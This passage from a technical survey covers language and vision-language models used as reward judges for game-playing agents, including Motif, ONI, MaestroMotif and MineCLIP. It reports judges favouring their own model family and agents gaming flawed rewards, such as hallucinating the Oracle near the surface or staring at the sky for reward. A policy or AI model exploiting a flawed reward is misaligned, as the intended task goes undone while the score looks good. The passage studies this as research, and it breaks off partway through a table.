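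Showing pairs in random order turns this bias into random error, because the better episode is equally likely to be in either position. This keeps the bias from skewing the ranking, but labels are still wasted. If a judge always picked the second item, all its labels would be useless, and the order check that Tu and colleagues used would discard them.

Order effects can also be small. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) compared records of language-model agents doing programming work. Their judge first received a separate written review of each record and used the full records mainly to check details. When they swapped the order, the average score for Claude Opus 4.7 against Claude Haiku 4.5 on the final result went from −0.39 to 0.35, where a negative score favours the agent shown first. Without an order effect, the two scores would be exact opposites. They differ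 in size by 0.04, and the order effect is half of that, about 0.02. Across two pairings and five criteria, the effect never exceeded 0.04. But these are averages, and a judge that favours the first position on some tasks and the second on others could produce the same result.

Podivilov and colleagues also found that judges favour agents from their own model family. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same contests between agents built on those two models and picked different winners in 23% of comparisons. In 18% of all comparisons, each judge picked the agent from its own family, and in 5% each picked the other agent. This bias matters only when the player is itself a language model, because a small network trained by PPO belongs to neither judge's family.

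### Long records

Long episodes are harder to compare, and swapping the order doesn't fix this. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,171 pairs of records in which language-model agents used software tools to carry out requests. Many of the worse records contained mistakes that are easy to overlook. A panel of language models had scored the records to decide which was better, and people checked a sample. The language models being tested as judges saw each pair in both orders. The most accurate, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70.0% across seven categories, and GPT-5 averaged 68.5%. On the hardest planning tasks with several rounds of requests, GPT-5 got 45.8%, which is worse than guessing.

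Accuracy dropped sharply once the input exceeded 32,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes), and several judges did worse than chance. Models that scored one record at a time declined more gradually, probably in part because a comparison doubles the amount of text. Raw records of complex games would be much longer. Even at ten tokens per action, a Dota 2 game with 20,000 actions would take 200,000 tokens, and a pair of games would take 400,000.

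The mistakes also followed patterns. Judges tended to prefer agents that made unnecessary tool calls over agents that simply answered. They gave credit for retrying after an error, even when the agent repeated the failed call unchanged. When a user changed a request halfway through, weaker judges rewarded agents for completing the original plan. A game-playing policy trained on verdicts like these could learn to take unnecessary actions, and random ordering would not prevent it.

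More recent judges still miss details in long records. For *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had people record themselves carrying out pairs of similar tasks on a computer, with a median length of 121 steps. Swapping the instructions within a pair produced recordings that look complete but fulfil the wrong request. In one, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the person draws a pentagon, then recolours and exports it as requested. Judges had to pass or fail each recording by itself. GPT-5.5, which could use tools to look through the screenshots, did best on the harder part of the test. It accepted 71.8% of the valid recordings and rejected 90.0% of the invalid ones, for an average of 80.9%. Its average was 68.6% when it instead received the whole recording at once. The smaller Qwen 3.6 27B did better without tools. Across the judges, the hardest mistakes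 to identify correctly were unwanted side effects, such as a message posted to the wrong channel.

These pass-or-fail verdicts can also serve as comparisons. If GPT-5.5 judged one valid and one invalid recording separately, and its errors were independent, it would pass only the valid one 0.718 × 0.900 = 65% of the time and only the invalid one 0.282 × 0.100 = 3% of the time. The other 32% would be ties. Two separate verdicts would therefore seldom reverse the order, and each would need only one recording in the input. However, they can't show which of two failures is better, which was the reason for comparing episodes.

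These accuracy figures don't show how well a judge will do on a particular policy. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues mathematically that a judge's error rates can depend on the trajectories it reads, so in general a rate measured on one agent doesn't carry over to another. A policy in training changes with every update, and a judge that is reliable on clumsy early play may be much less reliable once the policy has found an unusual way to score. The paper recommends auditing a random sample of verdicts. In a game, that would mean checking the sample against ground truth throughout training.

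## Language models that label game events

Records of whole episodes soon become too long for a language model to compare reliably, and judging a whole episode gives the policy only one reward, at the end. Some games describe events in words as they happen, for example with the message "The door opens." A language model can rate one of these short messages without reading the rest of the game, and the policy receives the rating as a reward when the event happens.

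### NetHack as a test

Most of this research uses NetHack, a 1987 game that draws its dungeon with letters and symbols. The player explores more than 50 levels, fights monsters, and gathers food and equipment. To win, the player must find the Amulet of Yendor and carry it back to the surface. The game generates a new dungeon each time, so an agent can't memorize a route, and death is permanent. A winning game takes people between 10,000 and 100,000 turns on average. The NetHack Learning Environment, released in 2020, lets programs play the game at high speed.

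Most researchers have trained their NetHack agents on the game's score, which rises with kills, gold and depth. The score is a poor measure of progress. Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* that an agent can raise it without limit by staying on the first level and killing weak monsters as they appear.

Another approach is to reward novelty, as Whidden first did in Pokémon Red. In random network distillation (RND), one network learns to predict the output of a second network whose weights are random and fixed. Its predictions are worse for unfamiliar screens, and the prediction error is the bonus. Zheng and colleagues note that novelty bonuses can work well in small environments but fail in those that an agent can't explore exhaustively in a reasonable time. NetHack produces almost endless new screens, and a novelty bonus doesn't indicate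 which of them lead to progress.

### Motif's reward from pairs of messages

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to supply that information. NetHack shows a message on about 10% to 20% of its screens, and Motif uses these messages as captions.

To collect them, the team trained PPO agents on the game's score for a billion steps, saving 100 episodes after every 100 million steps. They repeated this with ten random seeds, then drew 500,000 random pairs from the roughly 10 million observations.

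The judge was Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. The prompt instructed the model to write out background knowledge of NetHack, analyse the two messages, and then choose the one more likely to show progress, or neither. It also included a hint to prefer agents that increase the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down stairs. In one pair, the first message mentioned a staircase up and an orcish helm, and the second was "It's solid stone." The model chose the first because a staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon and a helm might help in combat. The choice was sensible, although a staircase up does not lead deeper. Given an empty message and "It's solid stone", the model answered that neither was better.

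The model gave a usable answer about 90% of the time. If an answer contained no clear choice, the program queried the model once more and dropped the pair if the second answer was also unclear. The program labelled pairs of identical messages as equal without querying the model.

A small network then learned to predict a reward from the message alone, using the Bradley–Terry loss. An answer of "neither" counted as a tie. The reward model stayed fixed after this stage.

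The raw predictions need two corrections before PPO can use them. If r_φ(m) is the predicted reward for message m, the agent receives

$$r^{\text{int}}(m) = \begin{cases} r_\phi(m)\,/\,N(m)^3 & \text{if } r_\phi(m) \ge \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here ε is the median of the predicted rewards, and N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode.

The threshold ε removes the lower half of the predictions to reduce the noise from the judge's mistakes. It also removes every penalty, including those for kicking a kitten and collapsing under a heavy load, two events whose messages were among those with the lowest predicted rewards.

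Dividing by N(m)³ leaves almost no reward for repetition. A message worth 1 the first time is worth 0.125 the second time and 0.037 the third. Even if the agent triggered it forever, the rewards would add up to only about 1.2. This rules out a simple loop like the one in the CoastRunners lagoon, but the agent can still collect the full reward for each differently worded message, such as those for killing a newt and killing a gecko. The count also makes the reward depend on what happened earlier in the episode, unlike a reward based on single steps.

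Without the count, the method failed. The judge labelled messages about armour and weapons favourably, so the agent kept seeking out these items. The version of the game used in this test had no actions for wearing or wielding them, and the agent made no further progress.

Finally, PPO trains a new agent on a weighted sum of the message reward and the game's own reward. When the game's reward was the score, equal weights of about 0.1 worked best. As the weight of the score increased, performance gradually fell to that of an agent trained on the score alone. If the game's reward has a weight of 0, the agent trains only on the message reward.

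### Higher scores without training on the score

An agent trained only on the message reward got a higher score than one trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both did better still. Klissarov and colleagues averaged these results over ten runs. Adding an RND bonus to the score gave little benefit.

The three agents also played differently. The agent trained on the score rushed down the stairs, because each new level brings points and often gold. As a result, it met dangerous monsters before it was strong enough to fight them. The agent trained on messages killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. The agent trained on both also fought well, but it went deeper and collected more gold, so it didn't live as long.

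The score can reward behaviour that few players would want. Each player starts with a pet cat or dog that helps in fights, but the agent trained on the score killed its pet 99.4% of the time, because the kill earns points and stops the pet from taking kills from the agent. The agent trained on the message reward alone killed its pet 33.4% of the time, though this rate varied widely between runs.

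The team also tested tasks with a single reward of 50 for reaching a given level of the dungeon. On the easiest task, reaching level 2, Motif learned faster than RND but ended up with a lower success rate. On the tasks for levels 3 and 4, agents trained on the game's reward never succeeded, with or without an RND bonus. Motif's agents made significant progress on both tasks from messages alone, and more when they also received the game's reward. On a harder task, finding a character called the Oracle deep in the dungeon, agents given the combined reward succeeded about 30% of the time, but mostly by learning to hallucinate the Oracle near the surface. This behavior disappeared when the team reworded the prompt.

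In 2023, labels from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 produced better agents on the level 3 and Oracle tasks than labels from the 7-billion and 13-billion versions. But when Zheng and colleagues reran Motif with Llama 3.1, they found no significant difference between the 8-billion and 70-billion versions on the Oracle and score tasks. The smaller model was probably good enough by then to rate messages from the first few levels, which are most of what these agents encounter.

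Designers can also change an agent's style by changing the prompt. Klissarov and colleagues removed the hint about score and added one of three instructions, each of which also ruled out some other kind of play. The table compares, over five runs, the resulting agents with one whose judge received no instruction.

| Instruction to the judge | Change in the intended behaviour | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
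| Prefer agents that maximize their gold | 106% more gold | 64% to 157% |
| Prefer agents that go down the dungeon | 17% more descents | 9% to 26% |
| Prefer agents that engage in combat | 150% more kills | 140% to 161% |

Gold and combat produce a message almost every time, which may be why they were easier to steer. The ten messages that rose most in the ranking under the descent instruction were about doors, pets, small objects and, in one case, a full moon. None mentioned stairs. As a side effect, the combat instruction raised the reward for attacking the pet.

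### Why a reward for an opened door helps

Motif's highest-rated messages included "The door opens.", "You find a hidden door." and a message about moving a boulder. These events are valuable only because of what the agent may find next.

Suppose a pile of gold lies 200 steps beyond a door. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for the gold is worth 0.13 when the agent opens the door. The agent has to find the gold many times before PPO learns that the door mattered and that most of the 200 steps in between did not. A reward for opening the door arrives immediately, even if the agent has never found any gold. The language model's background knowledge therefore serves the same purpose as the potential Φ in reward shaping, as a first guess at how promising a situation is.

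Motif lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping because no later penalty cancels the reward when the agent turns around and leaves. A policy could in principle earn more reward by opening doors than by finishing the game, although dividing the reward by the message count limits how much it can gain from any one kind of event.

In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) looked for direct evidence of this effect. In the 8-by-8 version of Door Key, they trained a reward model on a language model's preferences between randomly chosen moments of play. The reward model marked picking up the key and opening the door as important. An agent trained on it reached a high success rate in a fraction of the steps needed with the sparse reward.

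They also compared such reward models with the value functions of agents at different stages of training, in NetHack, the word game Wordle and simulated robot tasks. The correlation rose as the agents improved, as it should if the judge's preferences are a useful first guess at the value of a position. In Wordle, where the team could write a nearly optimal player in code, the correlation with that player's values was almost perfect.

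### The data problem

Motif's results on the staircase and Oracle tasks are less impressive than they look, because the method needs a varied collection of messages before training starts. An agent that wanders around the first level would rarely see the messages that matter. Klissarov and colleagues collected theirs from agents trained on the game's score, a dense reward that a sparse-reward task wouldn't provide. Collecting the messages also took another billion steps of play, which the comparisons of learning speed don't include.

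The collection did not have to come from very good play. Motif lost little performance when the team removed every pair with a message from an episode that scored more than 700 points, which left about 100,000 pairs. It stopped working when the limit was 400 points, which left a few tens of thousands of pairs. The stricter limit reduced both the quality of play and the number of pairs, so either or both could have caused the failure.

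Motif can fail completely when its episodes are collected without a useful reward. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) tested it on episodes from an agent that explored using RND, without giving the judge the task. DeepSeek-R1 70B supplied preferences based on a made-up task of reaching some destination. The resulting reward model correctly predicted 50.2% of held-out preferences, no better than guessing. NetHack suits Motif partly because language models already have knowledge of the game and its messages usually show whether something good has happened.

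### Labelling while the agent plays

In ONI, the system that Zheng and colleagues built, the policy and the reward model both start untrained. The language model labels messages from the agent's own play, so ONI doesn't need a set of messages collected in advance.

The policy plays 480 copies of NetHack at once on one machine. When an unlabeled message appears, the program adds it to a queue. A second machine runs Llama 3.1 8B, which takes the newest message in the queue, labels it and sends the label back. The two machines work asynchronously, so the games never stop to wait for a label.

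There are three versions of the reward:

- Retrieval. The language model marks each message as helpful (1) or unhelpful (0). The program stores the answers in a hash table, a structure that finds an entry quickly by its exact text. A message without an entry earns 0.
- Classification. The labels are the same, but a small network learns to predict the probability that a message is helpful. The agent earns 1 if the probability is above 0.5, so a message can earn a reward even if the language model has never labelled it.
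- Ranking. The language model compares pairs of messages, as in Motif, and a network learns a reward on a continuous scale. Since the collection of labels keeps growing, the program normalizes the rewards with a running average.

All three divide the reward by the cube of the message count. The prompts for retrieval and classification include worked examples. The message "You hear someone counting money." is helpful because gold must be near, while "That door is closed." is not helpful.

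The language model labelled about 810,000 messages over 2 billion steps of play, which took 19 to 20 hours. It labelled 0.04% of observations, at a rate of 11 to 12 per second. Labelling every observation at this rate would have taken about five and a half years. The game ran at 80% to 95% of its normal speed, and training the reward model caused most of the slowdown.

The system needed fewer than 810,000 labels. When Zheng and colleagues ran the language model on four graphics processors instead of one, it produced many more labels, but the agents did not play noticeably better. When the researchers discarded 99% of the labels, the retrieval version got much worse because it can reward only messages in its table, while the classification version did about as well as before.

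In the ranking version, the choice of messages mattered more than their number. The agent failed to learn when messages were sampled from a list in which each distinct message appeared only once, but it learned when the list kept its duplicates. Zheng and colleagues suspect that removing the duplicates undersampled the common messages. The blank message appears on most screens, so the reward model has to rate it accurately, but it rarely came up for comparison in a list of about 70,000 distinct messages.

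Zheng and colleagues compared the three versions with Motif on four tasks, with five runs each. Classification matched Motif on the score task and on reaching levels 3 and 4, but did somewhat worse on the Oracle task. Retrieval usually did almost as well, probably because the same few good messages, such as "You find a hidden passage", recur early in the game.

Ranking was no better than classification, although only ranking can give a rare artifact more reward than a few gold pieces. The agents may not have reached the parts of the game where that difference matters. When the agents trained on the intrinsic reward alone, classification beat Motif on three of four measures of progress (experience level, depth, gold and number of places explored).

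ONI reached similar performance to Motif without a score-trained agent or the extra billion steps, which removes the main objection to Motif. The approach still depends on NetHack's messages. A game that doesn't describe events in text would need a separate program or model to write the captions, and ONI was not tested with one in these experiments.

### Goals that differ only in word order

Another way to use language, which takes less compute, is to measure how similar an event is to a stated goal. ELLM, a method that Yuqing Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this idea. They tested it in Crafter, a small survival game modelled on Minecraft. The language model receives a description of the agent's situation and suggests goals, such as chopping down a tree. A text encoder turns the suggestion and a caption of what the agent did into lists of numbers, and the agent earns a reward if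 the lists are similar. Unlike a novelty bonus, the suggestions direct the agent towards things that make sense to do.

ELLM needs to run a language model for every observation, so Zheng and colleagues could not use it at NetHack's speed. They built a faster version with one fixed goal and no language model. It looks up a list of numbers for each word in a text and adds the lists together, which gives a vector e. The reward for a caption c with goal g is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, divided by the cube of the caption's count:

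$$r^{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{N(c)^3} \cdot \frac{e(c)\cdot e(g)}{\lVert e(c)\rVert\,\lVert e(g)\rVert}$$

This is a "bag of words" because the sum does not depend on word order. It came surprisingly close to Motif and ONI on the four tasks. Without the division by the count, it had no success on three tasks, so part of what looks like good judgment in these systems may come from the simple rule against repetition.

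Zheng and colleagues then gave the agents two opposite goals, collecting gold without killing monsters and killing monsters without collecting gold. With the bag-of-words reward, the two agents behaved almost identically. A short version of the goals shows why. "Collect gold but do not kill monsters" and "kill monsters but do not collect gold" contain the same seven words, so their sums are equal. The actual goal texts were longer and their words were not quite identical, but the sum still couldn't represent which activity "never" applied to.

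ONI's agents did follow the two goals, one concentrating on gold and the other on combat. The test favoured ONI somewhat, because its prompts included the worked examples, relabelled to suit each goal, so the language model received direct instructions about gold and kills as well as the goal.

### Playing compared with judging

A language model that knows enough about NetHack to judge play might also be able to play the game itself. In 2025, Klissarov and colleagues compared playing with judging in NetHack, Wordle, a set of difficult web tasks and simulated robot control. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, played directly. It received examples of good play, reasoned step by step and criticized its own choices before acting. The judges were smaller open models, Llama 3 for text and PaliGemma for images, and their judgments supplied the rewards used to train an ordinary reinforcement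 learning agent.

Agents trained on a weaker model's judgments did much better than GPT-4o in three of the four domains. GPT-4o matched them only on the web tasks, where actions are close to ordinary language. Telling GPT-4o what reward the judge would give did not significantly improve its performance.

The team suspected that the models did not understand what individual actions do. They asked a model to choose which of two observations would follow an action, or which of two actions had led to an observation, and it did relatively poorly at both. When a model had to write out the next observation, it was right 65% of the time on the web tasks, 28% in Wordle and never in NetHack. A judge doesn't need this knowledge, because its task is to recognize that an open door is good, and the trained agent learns which keys to press through practice.

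The comparison also covered four ways of turning a model's judgment into a reward. The model could compare two observations, give one observation a score from 0 to 5, write reward code, or supply a measure of similarity between the observation and the goal. Only pairwise comparisons worked in all four domains. Scores did nearly as well on the web tasks but much worse in NetHack.

GPT-4o had not practised, unlike the reinforcement learning agents, so the team also trained a language model to play. After a million samples from the environment, a language model trained to imitate experts succeeded 87% of the time, while the agent trained on a judge's preferences succeeded 72% of the time, using roughly 350 times less computation and no expert examples. A language model trained only by reinforcement learning reached 9%. Imitation gave the better player where a large set of expert games was available.

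The same work tested whether a judge could replace Motif's message count. The judge compared short sequences of play instead of single messages and was instructed to avoid repetitive ones. Agents trained this way explored NetHack about as well as those trained with the count, but performance collapsed unless the labelling continued during training and the reward model could take earlier observations into account.

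Later models play better, particularly with actions that suit them. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, tested 14 language models in NetHack without further training. The models acted through either single key presses or ready-made skills, which are short programs for jobs such as exploring a level or fighting a monster. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, reached level 4 in 3% of games with key presses and 84% with skills. This supports the view that single actions were a large part of the difficulty.

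Across the 14 models, a game cost an average of $4.35 with key presses and $0.59 with skills. A policy trained on a judge's labels has no such cost after training. Even with skills, GPT-5 was far from finishing NetHack, though newer models may get further. In *PRO-LONG* (2026), coding agents that kept a log of their play did significantly better in NetHack than the same kind of agent without one.

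### Separate rewards for separate skills

A single reward from messages works for general progress but works poorly for specific tasks with many stages. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) therefore splits the game into five skills and gives each its own reward. The Discoverer explores and collects items, the Descender and the Ascender look for stairs, the Merchant trades with shopkeepers, and the Worshipper uses altars to check whether items are cursed.

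The designer describes each skill in words. Llama 3.1 70B then compares pairs of observations for each skill, and a separate reward model learns from each set of labels. The judge also received the dungeon level, the experience level and what had changed over the last 100 steps, because messages alone did not give it enough context to tell the skills apart. A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, writes code that decides when each skill may start and should stop.

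One network learns all five skills, with an extra input that indicates which skill is active. The agent had to practise several skills in the same episode. When each episode contained only one, the agent did not learn to earn the rewards for most of the skills. The Merchant, for example, can't practise until the agent has reached a shop, and the Descender can take it there.

Once the skills are trained, a user describes a new task, and the larger model writes a short program that switches between the skills without training them further. Motif's agents and the PPO agents in the table trained separately for each task. The language model that played directly was a version of Llama.

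| Task | MaestroMotif | Motif | Language model as player | PPO with task reward and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the Gnomish Mines, a side branch | 46% | 9% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| Reach Delphi, the Oracle's level | 29% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Reach Minetown, a town in the Mines | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shop transactions, on average | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.01 |

Klissarov and colleagues also tested three tasks with several stages. In one, the agent had to move between the first three levels until it had 20 gold pieces and 25 kills, and then quit the game. MaestroMotif completed this task 24.8% of the time and the other two 7% to 8% of the time. Motif and the language model playing directly never completed any of the three. A program can track kills and gold with a few variables, whereas a policy with a single reward would have to learn the whole sequence from experience.

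Much of this success comes from the designers' knowledge of the game, which let them choose skills that closely fit the test tasks. A task that needed another skill, such as casting spells, would require new descriptions and new training. The data problem also remains, because the observations for labelling came from a Motif agent and recordings of human games.

More recently, Matthews and colleagues, who include two of Motif's creators, also used several rewards, but wrote them by hand instead of using a language model. The five reward functions are for revealing new parts of the map, going up a level, improving armour, eating and gaining experience. A controller network chooses a weight for each and changes the weights during the game, while a second policy acts to maximize the weighted sum. The controller trains only on the reward for revealing the map. Unlike the score, this reward can't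 grow forever on one level, because each level has a limited area.

After 40 billion steps, 20 times as many as ONI used, this method was the only one in the comparison that regularly reached both the Gnomish Mines and the Oracle. The benefit seems to come from more varied exploration. Raising the controller's discount factor, which gives later rewards more weight, had little effect.

All five rewards use quantities that NetHack already tracks, so a designer can write them without a language model. The work does not include a comparison with Motif or ONI, and it used a larger set of actions and much longer training. It is therefore unclear whether labels from a language model would still improve an agent at that scale.

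## Vision-language models that score the screen, and the cost of false positives

NetHack describes its events in words, but most games show only pictures. A designer without captions or access to the game's internal state has to compute the reward from the screen. Researchers first used vision-language models for this by measuring how closely the screen matched a written instruction.

### Similarity as a reward

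Most of these rewards rely on CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the other turns a piece of text into an embedding of the same length. The networks learn from a large collection of captioned images to give an image and its own caption similar embeddings, and an image and some other caption different ones. As in the bag-of-words reward for NetHack, the measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. Write c(o,l) for the cosine between the screen o and the instruction l. The reward calculation sets this number against the similarities for other instructions, known as negatives, and produces a probability:

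$$P(l \mid o) = \frac{e^{c(o,l)/\kappa}}{\sum_{l'} e^{c(o,l')/\kappa}}$$

A lower temperature κ makes small differences in similarity affect the probabilities more. Suppose the similarity is 0.30 for "milk a cow" and 0.25 for each of three other instructions. With κ = 0.05, the probability for "milk a cow" is 0.48. With κ = 0.01, it is 0.98, although the picture matches the words no better.

Finally, a threshold removes weak matches. One option is to subtract 1/N, the probability each of N instructions would have if they all matched equally well:

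$$r = \max\big(P(l \mid o) - 1/N,\ 0\big)$$

Another option is to give a reward of 1 if P exceeds a fixed cut-off and 0 otherwise. Either way, the designer can set a new goal by writing a new sentence.

### MineCLIP

Minecraft suits this approach because it has no score to maximize and players have uploaded a huge number of narrated videos. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained a version of CLIP called MineCLIP on 640,000 pairs, each a 16-second YouTube clip and its transcript. MineCLIP takes the last 16 frames as input instead of a single image, so it can detect movement.

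The team trained agents with PPO on MineCLIP's reward and also had them imitate their own highest-scoring episodes. On eight tasks where the game could check success, the agents received an additional reward for succeeding. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs.

| Task | MineCLIP and success | Hand-written dense reward | Success only | Ordinary CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 62.8% | 0% | 0% |
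| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 48.3% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 52.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1% | 41.9% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fight a spider | 80.5% | 87.5% | 47.8% | 0% |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3% | 49.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Fight a pigman | 1.6% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Fight an enderman | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |

MineCLIP helped much more than a reward for success alone. Fan and colleagues call it competitive with the hand-written reward because a statistical test found no significant difference. But the averages are 37% and 45%, and with eight tasks and such varied results, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

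Training with ordinary CLIP's score made agents worse at fighting spiders in Minecraft. Agents trained with only the success reward won 48% of the time, while those trained with CLIP's score never won. Fan and colleagues suspect that CLIP's rewards misled the agents because Minecraft's creatures look too unlike real animals.

Four other tasks, such as digging a hole, had no automatic check, so MineCLIP supplied both the reward and the final success labels. Its labels agreed almost perfectly with human judgments on 200 recorded episodes per task. An agent trained on MineCLIP's reward may still behave in ways those recordings don't contain, and if it learns to exploit a mistake in MineCLIP, the success labels will be wrong in the same way.

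Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023) found in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* that MineCLIP gives a similarly high reward whenever the target animal is in view, whatever the agent is doing. This is a problem in hunting tasks, because an animal flees when attacked and the agent needs a reward that rises as it closes in. When the task was to hunt a chicken, the agent tended to keep looking at the sky, apparently because this earned a high reward, and it never succeeded. Jiang and colleagues blame MineCLIP's misplaced rewards on YouTube clips whose narration doesn't match the picture.

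They cleaned the data and trained a new model whose score depends more on how large the target appears, as a stand-in for how close the agent is. Success at hunting chickens rose from 0% to 26%, and at hunting pigs from 1.5% to 31%. The new model hardly changed the results for milking and shearing, where the agent doesn't have to chase anything. Apparent size is only a proxy for success, since an agent could stand next to a cow without attacking it. The agents also received the game's success reward where one existed, which gives them an incentive to complete the task.

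A designer can also limit the reward an agent gets for looking at its target. In *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023), the agent receives a MineCLIP reward only when the score exceeds a baseline and sets a new maximum for the episode, so an agent that stands still in front of a sheep soon stops receiving reward. A score one point above the baseline gives a reward of only 0.005, compared with 1 for obtaining the target item.

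### Larger models, better rewards

*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) studied the harder case in which the agent has no other reward. It used CLIP models without further training on images from the test environments. The agent had to find, lift or move objects in Playhouse, a simulated home, and open apps on a simulated Android phone. CLIP compared each goal with negatives, which were other goals from the same environment. When the probability of the goal exceeded a threshold, the agent received a reward of 1 and the episode ended.

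Baumli and colleagues found that actual success rose with the model's reward, though the reward stayed somewhat higher because of the model's mistakes. They did not see reward hacking within their training budget. Among models from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, larger ones judged recorded episodes more accurately and produced better agents.

The wording of the goal also mattered. On the phone, "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]". Baumli and colleagues think this is because CLIP learned from captions, which describe what a picture shows and rarely give commands.

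These conditions suit a similarity reward. A single image can usually show that an app is open or that an object is in the right place. Ending the episode at the first reward also prevents the agent from looping to collect false rewards, because it can collect at most one per episode.

### Worse than novelty alone

Results were much poorer on longer tasks. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested similarity rewards in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in a MiniGrid task where the agent has to touch several objects in order, and in Crafter. The agent followed a list of written instructions, such as "climb down the middle ladder", and its reward depended on how well its play matched the current instruction.

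They tested two versions. Pixl2R scores only the latest frame, while ELLM−, a variant of ELLM with preset instructions, scores a stretch of recent play. Both used CLIP models that the team had trained further on expert play from each game. For comparison, they trained agents with DEIR, a novelty bonus that uses no language. The scores below combine success rates on the subtasks of each game, and higher is better.

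| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty (DEIR) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM− | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R and novelty | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM− and novelty | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

Agents guided by either similarity reward did worse than agents with the novelty bonus, and no better than agents with no added reward. In MiniGrid and Crafter, adding the similarity reward to the novelty bonus removed much of the bonus's benefit.

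Crafter is weaker evidence than the other two games. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed list of instructions hindered the agent, because it did not cover what to do when zombies attack. Even a perfect judge of whether the agent followed those instructions might have hurt its performance.

In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards over large areas of the map, even for falling off cliffs. The procedure for moving through the list of instructions made this worse, because it moved to the next instruction once the rewards for the current one added up to 2. An agent that received 0.5 on each of four steps would therefore move on, whether or not it had followed the instruction.

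### Two faults in the similarity score

Huang and colleagues trace many of the false positives to two faults. One, which they call state entanglement, is that similar sentences can describe very different results. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share most of their words, so their embeddings may be close, but the actions lead to different states.

The other fault, composition insensitivity, affects tasks with several parts. If the instruction is to pick up a tool and then fix a machine, the agent may earn a high score just for picking up the tool. It may also earn one for completing all the steps in the wrong order, such as servicing the machine before turning it off.

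To test for both faults, the team took correct pairs of play and instruction and altered one side so that the two no longer matched:

- They reversed the frames, or put "do not" in front of the instruction. A score that tracked changes in the game should fall sharply.
- They joined two recordings and their two instructions, then swapped the order on one side only.
- They joined two instructions but kept only one of the recordings, so that the play showed half the task.

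The models gave these altered pairs high scores, even though the team had included similar altered pairs in training as examples of mismatches.

The problem did not show up in ordinary accuracy figures. On held-out Crafter recordings, about 98% of the cases the models accepted were correct. But those recordings came from expert players, and a learning agent spends much of its time in situations no expert would get into.

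### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

A false negative is a success that the judge doesn't reward. Even if the judge missed every success, the agent would be no worse off than without it. A false positive rewards the agent for something that wasn't a success, which can teach it useless behavior that it then has to unlearn.

Huang and colleagues try to prove that this asymmetry holds in general, using a 2021 framework by Ching-An Cheng and colleagues. The framework treats the added reward as a heuristic h(s), an estimate of how much reward the agent can still earn from state s. If the judge wrongly counts an instruction as done, h(s) is too high, because the agent will have to go back and carry it out.

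The learned policy π can fall short of the best policy π* for two reasons. It may not be the best policy even for the modified rewards, which is a matter for the learning algorithm. The heuristic may also distort the task, and this bias has an upper limit:

$$\text{bias} \le (1-\lambda)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\sum_{t \ge 1}(\lambda\gamma)^{t-1}\big[V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_{t \ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}\big[h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big]\right)$$

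V* is the best possible return in the original game, and Ṽ* is the best possible return with the modified rewards. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller λ gives the heuristic more influence. The first sum grows when the heuristic is too low along the best policy's route, and the second grows when the heuristic is too high in the states the learner visits. Overrated states also draw the learner towards them, which can increase the second sum further.

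If the heuristic is "pessimistic", the second sum can't be positive. Pessimism requires that in every state, some action satisfies

$$h(s) \le r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')]$$

where r is the immediate reward and s′ the next state. Huang and colleagues show that a single overestimate can break this condition, and conclude that false positives raise the limit on the bias while false negatives do not.

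But a false negative can also violate the condition. Suppose a path of two states leads to a goal worth 1, with γ = 0.9, so the true values are 0.9 and 1. If the judge rates the first state correctly but wrongly gives the second 0, the condition for the first state becomes 0.9 ≤ 0 + 0.9 × 0, which is false. Huang and colleagues do not discuss this counterexample, but it follows from the definition. False negatives also increase the first sum. A higher upper bound on the bias does not mean that the bias itself is larger. The proof also assumes that one can tell from certain states whether the agent has fulfilled an instruction, which fits poorly with instructions about order.

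The stronger evidence comes from experiments with simulated judges in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent had to get through a designated door. Huang and colleagues read the agent's position from the game, so they could add particular errors to an otherwise perfect reward. The novelty bonus here was RND, and the learning score is the area under the reward curve, which is higher for agents that learn sooner.

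| Rewards used with PPO | Learning score | Runs that reached the exit |
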